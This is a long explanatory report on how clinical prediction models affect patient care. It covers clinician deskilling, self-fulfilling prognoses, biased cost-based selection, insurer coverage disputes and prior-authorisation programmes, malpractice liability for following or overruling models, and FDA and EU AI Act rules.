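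The Norwegian trial couldn't detect this kind of harm. Its less experienced doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, and there was no similar group that kept learning without the software. On average, the doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, long enough for ordinary practice to have improved their skills. A fairer test would randomly assign beginners to train with or without the software, then test both groups without it.

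In correspondence about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainees will wait for the software's marks and not learn to search systematically. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when the software was on. In the same correspondence, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that a doctor who searches less may use that attention better, for example to expose more of the bowel wall or decide which growths matter. They call this *skill reallocation*, and consider it unsafe only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else.

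### What a single session misses

How much clinicians follow a model may change with experience. The radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study came to follow it more, but *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that doctors respond less to colonoscopy prompts over a series of procedures.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found only 51 that dealt with such changes. It defines four effects by comparing clinicians who have had different access to the model. In the following invented example, the model itself never changes.

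| Access to the model | Right decisions in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never | 78% |
| For the first time in month 12 | 84% |
| Since month 1 | 81% |
| From month 1 to month 11, then removed | 74% |

The *immediate effect* is the change when a clinician first gets the model, here 84 − 78 = 6 points. The *habituation effect* is the further change from having used it all along, 81 − 84 = −3 points. Together they make up the *global effect*, the difference between always and never having the model:

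$$\underbrace{81-78}_{\text{global}} = \underbrace{(84-78)}_{\text{immediate}} + \underbrace{(81-84)}_{\text{habituation}}$$

The *skilling effect* compares clinicians who have just lost access to the model with those who never had it. In this example it is 74 − 78 = −4 points, a loss of skill. A single-session experiment measures only the immediate effect, so its estimate here would be twice the long-run benefit. In other cases the estimate could be too low, because clinicians may need practice before they can use the model well.

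A long trial can also mislead if each clinician has the model for only some patients. Suppose part-time use changes clinicians as much as constant use. The trial would then compare 81% with the model to 74% without it and report a gain of 7 points, when the real gain over never having the model is 3. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that something similar has inflated the results of colonoscopy trials. In their own data, the rate with the software (25.3%) was higher than on days when it was off (22.4%) but lower than in the months before it arrived (28.4%).

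Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a trial in which some clinicians always have the model, some never do, some start using it at different times and some stop at different times. The trial needs at least twice as many clinicians as time periods to have one on each schedule. It also estimates the global effect less precisely than a trial of the same size that gives clinicians the model either always or never.

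### When a useful model looks wrong

A model can appear less accurate when doctors act on its predictions and prevent the outcomes it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk. Doctors respond with early fluids and steroids, which halve the risk, so only 20 patients develop low blood pressure. Anyone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model predicts twice the true risk.

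In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) describe this problem. The more effective the model and the treatment are, the faster the model will seem to get worse. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting it to new data may not be the best response. In the example, a refitted model would give similar patients a risk of 20%. Doctors who treat early only when the risk is above 25% would then stop treating these patients early, and 40 of the next 100 would develop low blood pressure.

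A fall in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. *From model failure to system harm* reports that a model used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration raised more false alarms over time. The patients or their care may have changed, or some of the "false alarms" may have been correct warnings about patients whom clinicians then rescued. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign that the model is working.

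### When a harmful model looks right

The opposite happens when doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a bad outcome. Suppose an accurate model estimates that, with full treatment, 1,000 intensive care patients each have a 90% risk of death and another 1,000 each have a 20% risk. The hospital then withdraws life support from everyone in the high-risk group, and all of them die.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment withdrawn from the high-risk group |
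|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the high-risk group | 900 | 1,000 |
| Deaths in the low-risk group | 200 | 200 |
| Share of deaths that were in the high-risk group (sensitivity) | 82% | 83% |
| Share of survivors who were in the low-risk group (specificity) | 89% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.92 |

With only two risk levels, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It rises because the 100 high-risk patients who would have survived, contrary to the prediction, have died.

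If the model was badly wrong, and only 600 of the high-risk patients would have died with treatment, then withdrawing it causes 400 avoidable deaths. The new records still show that the model predicted a 90% risk and that everyone died, so no one can tell from them whether the prediction was right.

Retraining makes the problem worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, nobody finds out that such patients could now survive.

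Doctors can make the same mistake without a model when they judge treatment futile and stop it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, and looking at patients who were treated despite a prediction that they would do badly. But doctors may have kept treating those patients because they saw some reason for hope. If so, their survival would be a poor guide to other patients' chances.

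van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a model can harm patients and still score well. Their example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in people with advanced cancer. A hospital that used to treat everyone decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore stops treating the people who would have benefited. They die sooner, the gap between the two groups widens, and the AUC rises.

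What a change in AUC means depends on how doctors treated patients before they had the model. If every patient used to get an effective treatment and doctors now use the model to withhold it from those with a poor outlook, a higher AUC is a sign of harm. A lower AUC is a sign of benefit if no one used to get the treatment and doctors now use the model to give it to high-risk patients.

Good calibration doesn't show that a model is helping patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes had no effect on the outcome.

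These proofs cover a simple case, in which the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the rules about AUC are not a reliable test there, but the proofs do show that monitoring accuracy alone is not enough.

One solution is to build models that estimate a patient's risk under each possible treatment. A doctor would then see the chance of survival with and without ECMO. Such models need large randomised trials, or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They can't learn how a treatment works in patients who never receive it.

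### Checking by taking the model away

A hospital can measure how accurate a model's predictions are when nobody acts on them by hiding them from clinicians for a month while the software keeps recording them. Patients treated that month lose any benefit from the model. Comparing that month's results with other months' can also mislead, because other things may have changed. Clinicians who have lost skill will do worse without the model than they did before it arrived, which makes the model look more useful than it is.

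Randomly withholding the model removes the first of these biases, because it compares patients treated at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers have the model. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, and that the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

In an invented example, a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients a year and reduces their death rate from 20% to 18%. If the hospital hides the alert for a random 100 of them, about two more patients will die each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need to withhold alerts from roughly 3,500 patients, which would take 35 years. Thirty-five such hospitals could finish in one year, with about 70 additional deaths. If the model were harmful, withholding its alerts would save lives. Randomising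 by clinician or ward would avoid comparing the same clinicians with and without the model, but would usually require more patients.

Hiding a model's prediction of death from doctors is a less informative test of its accuracy if they withdraw treatment from the same patients anyway, because the hospital still won't know which of those patients could have survived.

Testing clinicians without the model carries less risk for patients. Radiologists could read a set of old images once a year, including some that the model got wrong. The test takes working time, and people may try harder in it than on an ordinary day. Testing with old images also doesn't suit colonoscopy well, because finding a growth depends partly on how the doctor moves the camera. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the software off, in routine work or simulation, and separate records of performance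 with and without it.

Such records make it easier to track a whole centre than a single doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, a centre would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the change and 800 from after it. It is also uncertain how much switching the software off would harm patients. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues note that several randomised trials found better detection with the software, while many observational studies found no benefit.

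## How do hospital administrators and insurers use predictions?

Hospitals and insurers use predictions to choose which patients get extra help, which appointments to double-book and how long to pay for care. An accurate model can do harm if it is built to predict the wrong outcome, or if an institution treats its forecast as a limit on care. Several laws now require a clinician to review refusals of care, but there is little evidence on how often these reviews change the decision.

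Administrators often use predictions to rank thousands of people for a fixed number of places, whereas a doctor decides whether one patient's risk is high enough to act on. When places are fixed, anyone the model ranks too high takes a place from someone else. The models often predict costs, lengths of stay or missed appointments, because institutions already record these. Patients seldom see the predictions, so they can't point out missing information.

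### Double-booking appointments

When patients miss appointments, clinics lose time that other patients could have used. A model can estimate each patient's chance of missing an appointment. The clinic can then book two patients with a high chance of missing theirs into one slot, and give patients with a low chance a slot to themselves. If each of the two patients sharing a slot has a 50% chance of coming, independently of the other, one will come on average, but a quarter of the time both will come and one will have to wait.

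The extra waiting therefore falls on people who already have trouble getting to the clinic, perhaps because of work or transport. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (*Overbooked and Overlooked*, 2022) studied a specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. Scheduling based on the predictions made Black patients wait longer than others. When the researchers added equal waiting times to the scheduler's goals, the gap disappeared with no significant increase in cost. A clinic could also use the same predictions to decide which patients to remind or offer a lift.

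### Predicting cost instead of need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that hospitals use to choose patients for these programmes. The study used the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

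The model predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. Primary care doctors received information about each of the other patients in the top 45% and considered whether to enrol them.

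The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

The model correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients but underestimated how ill they were, because their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest discrimination, lower trust in doctors, and practical barriers such as transport and childcare as possible causes.

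To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance, so the researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

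| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness almost doubled the share of Black patients, although the model found fewer of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million people. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this gap by 84%.

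A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, and the sickest patients are not always the ones a nurse could help most.

### What the reviewing doctors corrected

The doctors who reviewed the flagged patients could have corrected some of this bias by choosing sicker patients over those with higher predicted costs, but they corrected very little. The table compares the enrolled patients with simulated groups of the same size.

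| How patients were chosen | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted illness overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The difference between actual enrolment and random choice could easily be due to chance. The enrolled patients were also no sicker than randomly chosen patients would have been, so the review seems to have added little information about how sick patients were.

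This was an imperfect test of the doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, and doctors may have favoured patients who seemed likely to take part. Doctors also could not correct the model's decisions about patients in the bottom 55%, because it never referred those patients to them.

### When a forecast becomes a limit

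Insurers use predictions to decide what to pay for. The best-known dispute over this concerns Medicare Advantage, private plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. These plans cover care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a model that estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients.

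Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His estate and others sued UnitedHealth in November 2023.

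According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to decide coverage, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended, and that employees had to follow the model or risk losing their jobs. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal naviHealth documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the model's forecast, which is about five hours for a 20-day forecast.

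A good forecast of how long patients will need care can still be a bad limit on how long an insurer pays for each patient. Suppose five similar patients need 12, 15, 18, 25 and 30 days of care. The average is 20 days, so a well-calibrated model would predict 20 for each. An insurer that stopped paying on day 20 would cut off two of the five too early. A target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction would leave room for such differences if it applied to the average across many patients, but almost none if it applied to each patient. Some past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, in which case the predictions of a model trained on them would reflect those decisions.

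In a 2023 statement quoted by Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), a UnitedHealth spokesperson said that the company did not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The spokesperson described the tool as a guide that helped the company tell families and care providers what a patient might need.

In February 2025, the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. It let the other two proceed, based on UnitedHealth's insurance contract, which says that clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true.

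In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court refused requests for documents on staff incentives and the tool's financial benefits. The plaintiffs may therefore find it harder to prove how strictly staff had to follow the forecasts. By late September 2026, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, and there had been no trial.

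### Laws that require a person to review refusals

Since January 2024, Medicare's rules for private plans have required insurers to consider each patient's medical history, clinical notes and doctor's recommendations. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. In February 2024 guidance, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told plans that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending post-hospital care.

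California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision. Texas followed with SB 815, which bars automated systems from making a refusal, even in part. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgement.

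These state laws probably do little for patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage.

### The WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. But in January 2026, CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) programme in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can either request approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

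Private technology companies handle the requests. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) allows software to approve a request without a person but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. This delegates to software only decisions in the patient's favour, where a mistake wastes money rather than leaving someone in pain, as a wrong refusal can.

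The companies earn a percentage of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. If a doctor provides the care anyway and wins an appeal, CMS takes the payment back. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and pays less to those that perform badly. But if a patient gives up after a wrong refusal, the company keeps its payment unless CMS finds the mistake in an audit.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies about problems in the programme's first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and some had waited 23 days, although the limit was three. In Washington State, CMS questioned the company's pattern of denials. The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes.

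The letters do not show whether anyone lost care they needed, but some patients had more trouble getting it. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma farmer who spent 10 hours on the road to get one back injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval. Hospitals in Washington State reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

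The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing CMS. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue on the group's behalf for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, but its current funding expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has voted to bar further funding.

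### Does the required review change outcomes?

Neprash and Barnett compared the use of WISeR services in the six states with the rest of the country. In the programme's first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, so the approval requirement probably caused the declines. The fall in injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to about 9% in the next three, which suggests that the chaotic start caused some of the decline.

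Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether patients had needed the missing care, some of which may have been wasteful. CMS cites an evaluation of an earlier programme that required approval for regular non-emergency ambulance rides. The evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths.

The study also cannot show what the clinicians' review contributed, because the rules required it for every refusal. Refusals are not rare even with review. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. Officials there estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, though some of the rest may have lacked paperwork.

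A required review may also be a formality. A lawsuit alleges that doctors at the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one per second, which would be too fast to read the patients' records. In October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Slower reviewers might still defer to the software, particularly when they are busy, for the same reasons that clinicians sometimes follow a wrong diagnosis.

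Appeals provide some evidence that refusals are often wrong. Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed refusals for nursing-home stays ended in approval. The figure was 97% for requests naviHealth handled, so high reversal rates are not unique to that company.

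These percentages are not error rates for all refusals. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal may succeed because the doctor sends better documents. This is another case of selective labels, since nobody knows how the other 88% of appeals would have ended. If 80% of actual appeals succeed, the share of all refusals that would be reversed on appeal is

$$0.12 \times 0.80 + 0.88\,u$$

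where $u$ is the unknown share of unappealed refusals that would be reversed. The result is about 10% if $u$ is 0 and about 98% if $u$ is 1. The same problem affects the "90% error rate" that people often quote for nH Predict. It comes from the plaintiffs' figure for successful appeals, and they say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

A regulator could narrow this range by asking independent physicians to judge a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The regulator could also hide the software's recommendation from reviewers in randomly chosen cases, as in Ben-Michael and colleagues' study of judges, to learn how much reviewers depend on it. If reviewers refused far fewer requests when they could not see the software's recommendation to refuse, the software would be influencing decisions that the law assigns to people.

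## Who answers for a decision made with a model?

In the United States, Britain and Germany, a patient harmed by a decision made with a model would usually sue the clinician or the hospital, as they would without a model. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a clinician who overrules a correct model is more likely to lose the case. This gives clinicians a reason to defer to a model even when they have good grounds to disagree.

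### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury. A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the *standard of care*. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from a surgeons' society, defines this standard as the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty under similar circumstances. A radiologist who misses a faint pneumonia that most competent radiologists would also miss has made a mistake but has not been negligent.

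In the United States, a jury commonly decides whether the clinician met the standard, after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. In England, where a judge decides, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did and that opinion stands up to logic. The first part of this rule is called the Bolam test, after a 1957 case. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that a group of legal experts considers the test still valid when doctors use AI. But NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, says no English court has yet clarified how the test works in such cases.

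### Four cases, two lawsuits

Suppose a model predicts whether a 67-year-old man with a fever has pneumonia. The prediction can be right or wrong, and the radiologist can follow or reject it.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist follows it | Correct decision | Possible harm: did the radiologist trust it too readily? |
| Radiologist rejects it | Possible harm: why did the radiologist ignore it? | Correct decision |

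Only an injured patient has a claim, so courts normally see only two of these four cases. A radiologist who protects patients by rejecting bad advice gets no credit for it in court, because those patients have nothing to sue over.

Some legal scholars expected the law to discourage doctors from acting on a model's more unusual advice. They argued that a doctor who follows standard care is fairly safe from liability, so the safest way to use AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do (AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*).

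### What mock jurors decide

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction with about 2,000 US adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted a model about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The model recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated the decision from 1 to 7 on whether a reasonable physician could have made it, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

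Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with adults in both countries and with German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. The table gives the average ratings.

| Dose given | Model's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
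|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Much larger | Agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Much larger | Disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the model's agreement with the doctor raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Choosing the standard dose also raised the rating, as the scholars had predicted, but by only 0.68 points. By 2023, the two effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points among US adults. This may be because people had become less impressed by AI, but the wording of the question had also changed slightly.

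A doctor cannot choose what the model recommends, so the practical comparison is between accepting and rejecting the same advice. In 2023, US adults rated a doctor who rejected standard advice 0.71 points lower than one who accepted it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made almost no difference to the rating. German physicians were more lenient overall, and they rated a larger dose as highly as the standard one if the model had recommended the larger dose.

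Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how people judge radiologists who miss something that a model finds. They gave more than 1,300 people accounts of lawsuits, including one against a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports how often participants sided with the patient in that case.

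| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. The error rate in the third row was the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong, so participants who saw it learned that the AI misses some cases. Bernstein reports that people who knew the AI made errors also had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

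Hindsight may be one reason for the harsher judgement. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, it is hard to convince jurors that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. When a model has flagged the abnormality, jurors can already see it marked in the stored output.

In another experiment by Bernstein's group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI warning of bleeding in the brain. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 74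 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it. With samples of this size, the true difference could be from about 11 to 33 percentage points.

Participants may have taken the first reading as evidence that the radiologist had looked carefully. But the patient was no better off, because the radiologist overruled a correct warning both times. A hospital that adopted this workflow for legal reasons would still need to check its effect on accuracy. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, veterinary radiologists who judged first accepted fewer of the model's findings. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

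### From mock jurors to courts

Random assignment allows these experiments to isolate the effect of one fact, such as whether the model agreed. They are much less useful for predicting verdicts, so the 75% in Bernstein's experiments is not a radiologist's chance of losing in court. Participants answered alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear experts argue about how far a doctor should have trusted the model, and then deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

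Each scenario also begins with an injury, but a doctor's total legal risk depends on both how often a decision harms patients and how jurors would judge it afterwards. If a doctor is nearly certain that the model's advice is dangerous, rejecting it is probably safer legally as well as medically.

### The incentive to defer

Suppose a clinician disagrees with a model and has a probability $q$ of being right. If the two possible mistakes would harm the patient equally, the clinician should overrule the model whenever $q$ is above one half. A clinician who only wants to avoid losing a lawsuit would do a different calculation. Let $r$ be the chance of losing after wrongly rejecting the model, and $f$ the chance of losing after wrongly following it. Overruling the model carries a risk of $(1-q)\,r$ and following it a risk of $q\,f$, so overruling is safer for the clinician only if

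$$q > \frac{r}{r+f}$$

If $r$ is 75% and $f$ is 50%, roughly as in the first brain-bleed experiment, the threshold is 60%. A clinician who is 55% likely to be right should then overrule the model to benefit the patient, but follow it to protect themselves.

The pressure could be much stronger when a model raises an alarm. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm usually causes only an unnecessary test, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. If $f$ were 5%, the threshold would be 94%.

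The legal pressure to defer to a model applies before anyone knows whether the model is right, so it encourages clinicians to accept bad advice along with good. It might still have helped some of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, who gave the model too little weight.

The mock-juror studies did not measure whether fear of lawsuits changes what clinicians do. Tacconelli and colleagues think any effect is probably indirect, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' rules.

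### Telling physicians who is responsible

Clinicians might use a model better if responsibility were divided differently. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial on a Chinese research platform. The results cover 96 physicians, 24 in each of four groups. For each of ten written cases, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could then revise their own.

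One group read that the physician bore full responsibility for the diagnosis. Another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third, "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the model disagreed. The control group read nothing about responsibility. The last column of the table shows the mismatch between physicians' confidence and their accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

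| | Final diagnosis right | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no clear difference. Equal responsibility made their confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy. Their accuracy also fell, though that drop could be due to chance. The dynamic reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group, with a plausible range of 4 to 21. Physicians in the dynamic group changed their answers about as often as those in the equal group, so they seem to have been better at choosing when to change.

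The reminders may have worked by making physicians recheck their answers, rather than through their wording about responsibility. A group given a neutral reminder to check would have helped to separate the two explanations. Nobody in the trial faced real liability, and physicians who saw such reminders every day might start to ignore them.

### The rules in late 2026

A 2016 US statute exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, which rules out a model that reads X-rays (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must work with medical information, and it must make recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the software (Covington,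 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

In January 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The new guidance more clearly allows exempt software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. National Law Review reports that the FDA also removed most of the wording that automatically denied the exemption to software for urgent decisions. The agency will still consider urgency and the degree of automation when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis for the advice. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it was unusual for the agency to make these changes without asking for public comment.

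To make review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients and required data, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it (Frier Levitt). This information could help a doctor see that a model is unsuitable for children, for example, but it is less likely to reveal a wrong recommendation for a patient the model does suit. The condition also concerns whether the software is intended to allow review, so a developer can meet it even if busy clinicians never review anything.

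The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include most AI medical devices, because an independent body has to assess them before sale (Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*). The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

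Awareness of automation bias may not do much to prevent it, judging by the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much of the duty on developers, since the setting where people use a system also causes automation bias. It also argues that a requirement to enable awareness is hard to enforce.

These oversight rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)), postponed the rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, and those for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Before the amendments passed, Soares pointed out in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) that the Act is not retroactive.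 A system already on sale by the relevant date needs to comply only if its maker significantly modifies it, although systems for public authorities have a later deadline.

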